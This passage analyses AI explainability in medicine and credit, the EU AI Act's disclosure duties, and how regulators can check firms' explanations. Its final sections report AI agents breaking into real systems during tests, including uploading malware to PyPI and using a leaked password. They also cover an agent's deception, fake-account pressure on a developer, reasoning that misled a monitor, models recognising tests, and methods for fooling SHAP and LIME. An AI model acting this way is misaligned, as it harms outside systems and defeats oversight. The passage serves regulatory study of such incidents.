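Controlled experiments are a better guide than surveys to what explanations do. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2024, Prinster and colleagues asked 220 doctors to read chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI assistant, some of it deliberately wrong. The advice came with either a local explanation, which highlighted the relevant part of the X-ray, or a global one, which helped doctors understand how the assistant generally reached its conclusions.

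| AI advice | Correct diagnoses with local explanations | Correct diagnoses with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations helped doctors accept good advice, but when the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation. Doctors also tended to trust the AI more quickly with local explanations, whether or not its advice was right.

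If the AI is right with probability p, local explanations produce more correct diagnoses whenever 7.5p is greater than 2.5(1 − p). This is true for any p above 0.25, so a hospital with a good model might sensibly choose them. But it would gain because its doctors followed the model more often, so it should not count the explanations as a safeguard against the model's mistakes. The study also did not compare local explanations with no explanation.

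An earlier experiment, published in *JAMA* in 2023, did make that comparison. Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI models were systematically biased, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a result.

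| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 75.9% |
| Standard AI with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% |
| Biased AI with heat maps | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by about eleven percentage points, far more than the standard models raised it. Heat maps recovered only about two of those points. The plausible range for their effect ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the recovery could have been chance, but the study does not rule out a modest benefit.

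The result may depend on the kind of explanation. A clinician shown a coloured area has to guess why it affected the model's output, whereas the statement "the patient's age was the main reason for this diagnosis" might have exposed the bias at once. The clinicians were also reading cases on a screen and could not examine patients. Still, the results cast doubt on the American exemption, which relies on doctors to notice when software gives them poor advice. They also fit the FCA's experiment, in which people given more information about a credit algorithm were worse at spotting its bad logic.

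### Validation in place of explanation

In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The Lancet Digital Health* that current explanation methods offer false hope for decisions about individual patients. A heat map shows where in an image the important information was, but not whether the model used it sensibly. Doctors tend to assume the model used whatever they would have looked for themselves, so a heat map over the right part of a lung can make a bad diagnosis look well founded. Ghassemi and her colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation in many different groups of patients, and they draw a comparison with medicines. They still see a use for explanation methods when developers look for faults or auditors examine a whole model.

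The experiments support their argument about heat maps. But the argument is weaker against models that people can interpret directly, since Rudin, too, objects to black boxes because later explanations of them may be wrong. It is also weaker against explanations that a doctor can check independently. If OncoFlow misreads whether a tumour has spread to the lymph nodes, a doctor who sees the extracted fact beside the original report can correct it. Validation might show that such errors happen in 5% of cases, but it cannot show whether this patient's case is one of them.

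Validation also depends on a reliable standard to measure against. In the Airlock, Octopath detected 32% more dividing cells than pathologists, and molecular staining suggested that many of the extra cells were real. A test that treated the pathologists as always right would have counted the extra cells as mistakes. The developer needed biological evidence to show that the tool might be better than the pathologists it was measured against.

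The case for explanation is strongest when a model's performance varies between hospitals. Suppose a model detects pneumonia well at a hospital that uses a portable X-ray machine only for its sickest patients. The model has learned to treat the machine's label on the image as a sign of illness. At a second hospital, which uses portable machines for everyone, it diagnoses pneumonia in nearly all patients. A validation study there would reveal the failure even if no one knew the cause. But someone who knew that the model relied on the label could predict which other hospitals would have the same problem, and could fix it by removing the label from the images.

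A regulator could require validation for every device and demand a causal explanation when a device's performance differs between hospitals or patient groups, or changes after an update. The manufacturer would then know which difference to explain, and could test its explanation by changing the suspected cause and measuring performance again.

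## What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI systems used in both credit decisions and devices, and gives different information to different people. If a bank refuses someone credit, that person can learn what part the AI system played in the decision. The bank's staff must be able to interpret the system's output. Authorities can see the provider's design choices and training data, and sometimes the code or the model itself.

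Most of these duties concern high-risk systems, which fall into two main groups. The first, listed in Annex III of the Act, covers sensitive uses such as hiring. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that evaluating people's creditworthiness is one of these uses, so the model that refused the translator belongs in this group. The second, under Annex I, covers products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices that an outside body must assess.

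### New dates and an exemption for older systems

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for products a year later. In July 2026 the EU postponed both with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for products.

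A high-risk system that reaches the market before its compliance date is exempt from nearly all of the Act until its design changes significantly. The Omnibus extends this exemption to every later unit of the same type and model. A firm that sells a credit-scoring model to one bank in November 2027 could therefore sell the same model to other banks in 2029 without meeting the new requirements. The firm would have a reason to avoid major improvements, including any that would make the model easier to explain. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed.

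### Whether the bank's assistant is high-risk

The assistant answers questions and does not decide who gets a loan. If it is intended only to answer questions, it is probably not high-risk, and the Act's main requirement is that customers know they are talking to an AI system. That classification would change if the bank used the assistant to read the translator's accounts and rate her chances of repaying.

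The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 would make it harder for a provider to avoid the high-risk rules by saying little about what its system is for. As the law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the high-risk duties would apply to a multi-purpose system unless its provider consistently excluded high-risk uses in its technical documentation, marketing and contracts. A contract that forbids credit assessment would not be enough if the sales brochure promised to "spot customers who will repay".

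The guidelines were not final in July, when FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) listed them among the documents the Commission still had to issue.

If the bank ignored the exclusion and used the assistant to assess applicants anyway, it would become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25, with a provider's duties. The original provider would then have a duty to help, which the Omnibus strengthened. It would have to hand over documentation, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and give technical access for testing. But this duty does not apply if the original provider clearly said that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The exclusion that keeps the original provider out of the high-risk rules therefore also frees it from the duty to help, and the bank could have to document a model it cannot examine.

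### What the bank's staff must be able to interpret

The Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, including the Omnibus changes. Article 13 of that version requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". On a narrow reading, the bank's staff need to know that the translator's score of 530 is 70 points below the cut-off, and how often people with that score fail to repay. On a wider reading, they also need to know that her missed payment lowered her score by 50 points.

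Recital 72, part of the Act's introductory text, supports the wider reading because it says deployers should be able to understand how the system works. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves.

The provider must also supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the circumstances in which it may cause harm. "When appropriate", they include its performance for particular groups and information about the training data. "Where applicable", they describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. A provider whose system has no such ability might say this item does not apply, but it would still have to satisfy the general requirement.

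Article 13 ties the degree of transparency it requires to the duties in Section 3 of Chapter III, but the bank's duty to explain a decision to an applicant is in a different chapter. A provider could therefore argue that it has given the bank everything Article 13 requires, even if the bank still cannot answer the translator. The bank should settle in its contract what the provider must supply before it buys the model.

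Under Article 14(4)(c), the people who oversee the system must be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available". The Act mentions these tools as an example, so it does not require providers to supply SHAP scores or any other particular explanation. Article 14 also requires overseers to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and be able to override or stop the system. All these requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

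*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that Article 14 particularly targets risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Overseers are thus a last line of defence, and the experiments with doctors suggest that explanations do little to make them more effective. An authority should ask for evidence that overseers catch errors, and should not treat an explanation tool as proof that they do.

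In practice, Articles 13 and 14 mostly concern the inputs and the meaning of the output. Neither mentions system prompts, fine-tuning or internal components.

### What the provider must write down for authorities

The provider of a high-risk system must also prepare technical documentation. Its readers are authorities and notified bodies, the independent organisations that certify some products before sale. Annex IV sets out the minimum contents:

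- Point 2(b) covers the general logic of the system, the key design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters".
- Point 2(d) covers the training methods and, where relevant, the origin, selection, labelling and cleaning of the data.
- Point 2(e) covers the human oversight that the system needs, including technical measures to help deployers interpret its output.

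Annex IV covers much more than inputs. If a provider fine-tunes a model with rewards, the rewards are a large part of what the system is designed to optimise for, so the documentation should describe them. Annex IV does not mention system prompts, but a provider would find it hard to leave its own prompt out of the key design choices. If the deployer adds another prompt later, the provider's documentation will not contain it.

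"Parameters" is ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means a model's weights, and nobody could describe the relevance of 100 billion of them one by one. It is more sensible to read the Act as saying that the provider should describe the factors that matter most, such as missed payments and card use. A provider might instead describe a circuit inside the model, but Mahale's experiment showed how much such a description can depend on the analyst's settings.

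The file must also describe relevant changes over the system's lifetime and include signed, dated test reports. An investigator could use these to find out when a fault appeared and what the provider knew. To establish which training choice caused the fault, the investigator would usually need more, such as saved versions of the model and each reward signal's scores for sample answers, neither of which Annex IV requires.

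Smaller companies can give the same information in a simplified form. The Omnibus extended this option to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger firms.

### When an authority can look further

The documentation relies on the provider to describe its own work accurately, but Article 74 lets the national authority that enforces the Act check it against the data. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the authority has full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, but only "where relevant and limited to what is necessary". The authority can work remotely, so the provider does not always have to hand over copies.

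Source code is harder to obtain. The authority must give reasons, and the code must be necessary for assessing whether the system meets the high-risk requirements. The authority must also have exhausted the tests and audits it can carry out with the data and documents, or have found them insufficient. This rule is a specific form of the necessity test in EU law. The authority starts with records and seeks deeper access if they are insufficient, much as in the two letters to the bank's provider.

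The rule may still not cover the model's internal components. A good neural network and a bad one can run on identical code and differ only in their weights. If "source code" does not include weights, an authority could get access to the code and still be unable to look for a self-employment feature.

The Act is clearer about notified bodies, which under Annex VII can demand access to the trained model, "including its relevant parameters", once other means have failed. This power extends to products such as medical devices but not to credit scoring, because biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that may need a notified body. The provider of a credit-scoring model assesses its own compliance, and no outsider has to examine the model before it goes on sale.

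Under a separate rule in Article 74(6) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the authority that already supervises a bank or other financial institution generally also oversees the AI systems that institution uses. A banking supervisor knows the lender's business but may have few people who can test a neural network.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as a national equality commission, can also obtain the documentation if they need it for their work. Since the Omnibus, they have to request it through the authority that enforces the Act, though they can still ask the firm directly where other laws give them that power. An equality commission could use the provider's tests for discriminatory effects to look for patterns that can't be seen in a single refusal letter.

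### What a refused applicant can ask

The applicant sees none of that documentation. Article 86 gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in reaching the decision and of the decision's main elements. She must ask the deployer, in this case the bank. The right covers decisions based on the output of any Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

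Suppose a loan officer refuses the translator after looking at her score. The bank could tell her that applications scoring under 600 normally fail, that she lost points for a missed payment and for heavy card use combined with a short credit history, and that the officer checked her accounts but saw no reason to depart from the score. An American refusal letter would not include the last part, from which she can learn whether a person really considered her case and so whether it is worth asking for a second look. The bank's explanation would not cover how the provider trained the model.

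The right in Article 86 is narrow because it applies only where EU law does not already provide one. The GDPR already covers decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Article 86 therefore matters most where a person weighs the score alongside other evidence. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86's practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR right.

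Article 86 also leaves out most patients, because it covers only systems that are high-risk under Annex III. A program that reads X-rays, for example, is high-risk under Annex I because it is a medical device.

### Whether Article 86 was postponed

Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Article 113. The Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, as the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date for Article 86. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not discuss Article 86 by name but says that every provision the Omnibus did not postpone applies from that day.

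It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. The article refers to "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but the EU has postponed the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that no credit-scoring model will legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Annex III already identifies the systems well enough.

The exemption for older systems is a bigger obstacle for her. It covers all of "this Regulation" except the bans on certain practices, not just the chapter on high-risk systems. Read literally, it also removes Article 86 for any model that was on the market before December 2027 and has not changed significantly since. The translator's right could then depend on when the bank's supplier last redesigned its product, which she has no way of knowing. A court might prefer a reading that protects her, since the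 exemption's stated purpose is to give providers time to adapt, and explaining one decision takes little preparation. Until this is settled, an applicant who wants an explanation should rely on the GDPR where she can.

### How much Article 86 demands

The European Consumer Organisation, BEUC, argues for a generous reading in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It says the bank should disclose the system's purpose, the specific data it used, and how that data led to the result. BEUC also wants the explanation to help a consumer recognise a breach of the Act, such as missing human oversight, biased data or poor validation.

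The argument rests on what the explanation is for. In the Austrian phone contract case, the Court of Justice decided what counts as meaningful information by asking what the customer needed to use her other rights. Article 85 of the AI Act lets people complain to an authority about a breach, which they can do only if they are able to notice it. BEUC quotes the law professor Margot Kaminski, who similarly argues that a person with a right against discrimination needs to see which factors went into the decision.

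Austria's social ministry hosts material that describes a similar purpose. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025) examines the theoretical basis of Article 86. The accompanying *Business manual* (2025) tells firms that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court.

The wording of Article 86 weighs against the widest version of BEUC's claim. The article provides for an explanation of the decision and the system's role in it, but does not mention whether the provider complied with the Act. A bank that bought its model may not know whether the training data were biased. Authorities receive the documents that might show this, under trade-secret safeguards that would offer little protection if every refused applicant could request the same material.

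More information might not help her find the fault. Participants in the FCA's experiment often missed bad logic, and a validation report would be harder to judge than anything they were shown.

A more modest version of BEUC's argument is convincing. The bank knows which data it used, whether a person reviewed the case and what that person could change. If it tells the translator, she may notice that it used someone else's missed payment or that nobody looked at her accounts. She can then complain, and the authority can use its own powers to investigate whether there is a deeper fault. BEUC proposes this two-step process.

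BEUC also wants deployers to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. Firms can object that Article 86 gives a person the right "to obtain" an explanation, which suggests the person has to ask. They have less reason to resist another proposal, that deployers who think no explanation is due should say why within a short, fixed time. This would cost little and would reveal whether banks were relying on the exemption for older systems.

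BEUC wants the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, to settle these questions in guidelines. The Act does not require the Commission to write any on Article 86. Its list of required guidelines, as amended by the Omnibus, includes some on the duties of providers and deployers in Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26. FPF's timeline gives no date for guidance on Article 86 or for joint guidance with data protection authorities.

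Technical standards could settle some questions about Article 13, such as what counts as "sufficiently transparent" for a credit-scoring model. A provider that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, each provider has to describe its own solution in the technical documentation, and two providers may choose very different ones.

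### What providers of general-purpose models must disclose

The assistant runs on a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many tasks. Providers of these models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025, whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 53 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

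The technical documentation goes to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and to national authorities if they ask. According to *Obligations on GPAI providers*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, it includes the model's architecture, number of parameters and training process. Annex XI also requires the key design choices and what the model is designed to optimise for, in almost the same words as Annex IV. For the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, the provider must also describe adaptations "including alignment and fine-tuning".

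The provider of the bank's model would therefore have to record that it rewarded cautious answers to questions about money, at least if it regarded this as a key choice. But the provider could describe this accurately without knowing that the reward would lead the assistant to discourage freelancers. OpenAI knew it had added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training and still did not foresee the flattery. An authority can use the documentation to list possible causes, but would then need an experiment to find out which was responsible.

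The bank gets less information, under Annex XII, which covers what a provider tells firms that build on its model. This includes how to integrate the model and what type of data went into training, but not the reasons for training choices. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model may fall outside these rules. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, such a firm generally becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. If an intermediary had made the model cautious before selling it to the bank, Annex XI might not require anyone to record that choice.

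The public summary covers only data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks providers to name their main data collections and, for text they gathered from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Smaller firms can list fewer. A provider that collected text from two million domains would list 200,000 of them. From that list, a supervisor could see whether forums for the self-employed were among the largest sources.

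### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, adds detail to these duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The transparency chapter includes a form for the technical documentation. The safety chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, goes further than the Act's own lists at one level, because providers that sign it agree to give the AI Office a report on each model that includes the system prompt and the principles the model should follow. The system prompt here is the provider's, so the report would not include the bank's line about applications "likely to fail".

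Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect. Following one does not create a legal presumption that the provider complies with the Act, although a provider may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### When the Commission can examine a model

The Commission can check what a provider writes. Article 91 allows it to request the documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Like Article 86, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026 because they are in Chapter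 IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone.

If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because the provider of the underlying model withholds information, it can ask the AI Office for that information. Article 75 gives the Office 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

The Omnibus added a broader power for cases where one firm, or one group of companies, makes both the model and the system built on it. The AI Office can order the firm "to provide access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems", and to keep any data and documents the Office may need. The text does not limit the explanation to a particular level, so the Office could ask about a prompt, a reward signal or a feature. It could also bring in outside experts to check the answer. A firm that disobeys risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is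 higher.

During an inspection, the Office's officials can also question staff. If the firm will not give correct or complete answers, the Office can impose a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. For a firm with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, or €10 million a day, the penalty could be up to €500,000 a day. Where national law requires a judge's permission for the inspection, the judge must check that any coercive measures are not excessive.

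The AI Office does not have this exclusive role for medical devices and other regulated products, or for systems that banks provide as part of their financial services. If the bank built the assistant itself using a model it bought, the national authority would be responsible for the assistant. If the model's provider sold the bank a finished assistant, the AI Office would supervise the provider, and a national authority would still supervise the bank.

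### Who could trace the bad advice

Suppose the bank bought the finished assistant from the model's provider, and its credit-scoring model reached the market in 2028. The table shows who could get an explanation of each under the AI Act.

| Level of explanation | Credit-scoring model | Loan assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The applicant, from the bank; the bank's staff, from the provider's instructions | The AI Office, by order; the customer has no right to one |
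| System prompt | The model has none | The AI Office, by order |
| Fine-tuning choices | The financial supervisor, from the technical documentation if the model had any later training | The AI Office, from the model's documentation or by order |
| Training data | The financial supervisor, including the data sets themselves | Anyone, in outline, from the public summary; the AI Office, in more detail |
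| Internal components | The financial supervisor may get the source code as a last resort, but its right to the weights is unclear | The AI Office, by order or by evaluating the model |

In principle, an authority can examine the assistant more closely than the credit-scoring model. But the AI Office can use its powers only to supervise compliance with the Act, and telling self-employed customers not to apply does not in itself breach the Act. The Office would need to suspect something else, for example that the assistant was assessing creditworthiness, which would make it high-risk. It could then order the provider to show how the assistant treats customers who mention their income or employment, and to hand over the prompt.

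If the answers showed that the assistant only gives general advice, and does so badly, the Office would have no further reason to ask why. The translator's complaint would then be a matter for the authorities that enforce consumer, banking or equality law, and their power to see the provider's training records would depend on those laws.

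## How a regulator can check an explanation

When an authority asks why the bank's assistant discouraged self-employed customers, the firm under investigation usually writes the answer. It knows the system best, but it would rather name a cause that another firm is responsible for. If the bank's prompt and the provider's training both contributed, each firm can blame the other without lying.

### Explanations that hide the cause

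A firm that wants to mislead a regulator can do so with standard explanation methods. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues deliberately built models that decided by race or sex, then used LIME and SHAP to explain the decisions. The explanations often named harmless variables instead. Both methods test a model on artificial cases, and these models treated artificial cases differently from real people. Volkswagen cheated in a similar way. In 2015 it emerged that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them.

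*Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge et al., 2023) later showed that a firm can produce a misleading explanation without altering the model. The researchers selectively chose the people with whom SHAP compared each case. This reduced the apparent importance of a sensitive variable by up to 90%, and the statistical checks they tried did not detect the manipulation. These experiments show that such deception is possible, but they are not evidence that lenders practise it.

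Bordt, Finck and colleagues concluded in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) that a firm whose interests conflict with the recipient's can choose whichever explanation suits it. A complex model allows many explanations, and there is no agreed way to tell which is right. The recipient cannot detect a self-serving choice without access to the model, and an authority with access could test for discrimination directly instead of relying on the explanation.

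The argument against accepting an explanation as proof of innocence is strong. But an examiner needs to know what to look for in a direct test, and the firm's explanation can help because it has testable consequences. If the bank says a line in its prompt caused the bad advice, the advice should have begun when the bank added the line and should stop when someone removes it.

### Five ways to check

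The checks below run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the explanation with logs and version records | A supposed cause that came after its effect | Which of two changes made on the same day mattered | Hours or days, if the records exist |
| Rerun the system with the named cause changed | Whether that cause makes a difference | Causes that nobody has named | Days, and a working copy of the old version |
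| Run independent statistical tests on outcomes | Patterns across many people | Why the pattern exists | Weeks or months, statisticians and personal data |
| Have a second analyst repeat the firm's work | Results that depend on the first analyst's choices | Mistakes that both analysts make | About as much as the original analysis |
| Experiment on the model under supervision | Causes in the training or inside the network | Behaviour that the experiments do not trigger | Specialists, computing power and some risk to secrets |

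Suppose the bank blames a line it added on 3 March. A complaint from 27 February about the same advice would refute this in minutes. But the bank keeps the records and could change them. It can make later tampering detectable by sending the regulator a digital fingerprint of each file on the day it starts using the file. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole file, and changing one comma produces a different code. The regulator cannot work out a model's weights from the code, but it can check whether a file it receives later is the original.

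A matching fingerprint does not prove that the bank used the file to answer customers. To test that, the regulator can rerun some logged conversations with the file and see whether it produces bad advice about as often as in the logs.

Reruns such as the line-removal test are more reliable if the regulator chooses the questions. It should take them from real conversations where it can, since the models in Slack and colleagues' experiments misbehaved only on realistic cases.

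A second analyst can repeat the work only if the first one recorded every choice. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a biology standard that lists the minimum researchers must report about certain gene experiments so that others can interpret and reproduce them. Circuit analysts have no such standard, and they can reach different results from the same model.

Analysts who agree on the facts may still judge them differently. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), reviewers for the nonprofit, which evaluates advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But the reviewers, who had seen non-public data, thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

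Supervised access can be expensive even when an investigation is narrow. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff and a contractor for Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first gave them two days on its premises, then invited them back twice. They could examine only one week of activity and answer only a fixed list of questions. OpenAI covered the cost of the AI they used to read the transcripts, which would have been about $400,000 at normal prices.

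An OpenAI model that had itself played a minor part in the attack did most of that reading. At least one AI summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. A regulator that needs AI to read the evidence should use a different firm's model where it can and check a sample of the summaries by hand.

Even with these limits, the outside investigation added a great deal. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, wrote that OpenAI's own report left most of the important questions unanswered and that METR's revealed far more.

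### The Apple Card inquiry

A regulator can sometimes settle the main question without examining the model's internal workings. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the new Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent could not explain the difference. Goldman Sachs made the credit decisions. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the regulator examined them.

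The department obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints. It used regression, which estimates how much each variable is associated with an outcome when the others stay the same. A simple version for credit limits would be:

limit = b₀ + b₁ × woman + b₂ × credit score + b₃ × income

"Woman" is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so b₁ is the difference in limit between a woman and a man with the same score and income. Invented figures show why this differs from comparing averages:

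| Applicants | Men | Men's average limit | Women | Women's average limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High credit score | 700 | $11,000 | 400 | $11,000 |
| Low credit score | 300 | $4,000 | 600 | $4,000 |
| All | 1,000 | $8,900 | 1,000 | $6,800 |

Women's limits are $2,100 lower on average, but women and men in the same credit band get the same limit, so b₁ would be zero in a regression that controls for credit band.

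The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. It also read several thousand pages of records and found no evidence of intentional discrimination. Then it asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. In every case the bank could name the factors, such as debts, income or missed payments, and its decisions appeared to follow its own policy. Couples who shared their finances often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

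The department therefore found no unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the bank for poor customer service and transparency. The bank could explain its decisions to the regulator but had left customers confused. Federal law required the bank to give reasons for refusing credit but not for setting a low limit, and customers had to wait six months before they could appeal. The bank dropped the waiting period soon after the complaints, and the Apple Card website now describes the data behind its credit terms. If the department had looked only at the bank's poor explanations to customers, it might have concluded that the model was biased.

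The statistical finding has limits. Comparing people within the same credit band, as the invented table does, hides any unfairness in the scores that determine the bands. The department itself warned that lawful credit scoring can perpetuate past discrimination. Its public report also omits the regression's variables and estimates, so outsiders have to take the department's finding on trust.

### Anthropic's account of its models' break-ins

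Statistics are less useful when there are only a few incidents and each is long and complicated. Anthropic faced this problem when it investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of programs. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a real security firm's database.

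Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026), treated them as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic revised this view and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. Its new account gives causes at several levels.

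| Level | Main evidence | What an outside body would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Test set-up | The internet was open, and the instructions did not state which systems were in scope | The instructions and the test partner's configuration records |
| Written reasoning | Shown its tool results one at a time, Mythos 5 judged 79% to come from real systems; during the incident it clearly did so in about 1% of actions | The transcript, and access to the model to repeat the comparison |
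| Internal activity | In 44 of 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, an interpretability tool gave signs that they were real | The weights and the tool |
| Training | A version with more training on respecting limits scored 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5 (lower is better) | Saved versions, training tasks and computing power |

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check how the model explained away signs that the internet was real. Repeating the experiments is harder because the safeguards on Anthropic's released models would normally block such a task.

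Anthropic's reruns of a decision by Claude Opus 4.7 corrected conclusions that an investigator might have drawn from the logs. The model had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In the reruns, it engaged with the real company's system in about 69% of cases. Adding a record showing that the company was real barely changed the rate (67%), but adding a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and an explicit ban cut it to zero. The model therefore attacked because it assumed it had permission, not because it mistakenly believed it was in a simulation.

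In another incident, an unreleased research model stopped when it recognised a real company's name. But when Anthropic replayed up to ten further actions from that point, the model backed off in only 5.5% of runs. An investigator who had only the log might wrongly conclude that the model reliably stops once it knows a target is real.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its monitoring systems would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when the model's written reasoning was included, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about 50% without the reasoning. An inspector who reads a firm's explanation before looking at what the system did could be misled in the same way.

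The training explanation is the least certain. Anthropic found no single root cause. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one that employees found much more usable, which lacked some early exercises in accepting failure when a task is impossible. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake that probably made the model worse. But the two versions also differed in another reward, and the experiment in the table used a broader set of exercises than Anthropic had left out. The experiment is good evidence that more of this training would have helped, but it does not show how much harm the omission did. An investigator could learn more by running both original versions in a replica of the incident, if Anthropic kept the unreleased one.

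The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Mythos 5 used fake accounts to push a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise tests. Good results in another ordinary test would not settle this, because they would fit both explanations.

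Preparing for an outside check can uncover evidence that an internal search missed. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a set that also had internet access. Staff found that set in August while preparing material for METR, and it contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

METR's agreement to investigate the incidents gives it wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was also getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish all its evidence because some of it was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors.

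The public still depends on what the firm lets evaluators publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions. Anthropic did redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how far AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A regulator with legal powers could read that evidence in confidence, and the firm could not end the regulator's access.

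### When to look deeper

Few authorities could investigate every system as closely as Anthropic examined these incidents, and legal proportionality would rarely allow it. A regulator can instead collect routine records from every firm and look for deeper causes only when it has a reason. It should announce these reasons in advance, so that firms know what to expect and cannot treat each request as negotiable. Three reasons seem sufficient: a serious incident, missing or inconsistent records, and a pattern that the firm's explanation does not account for.

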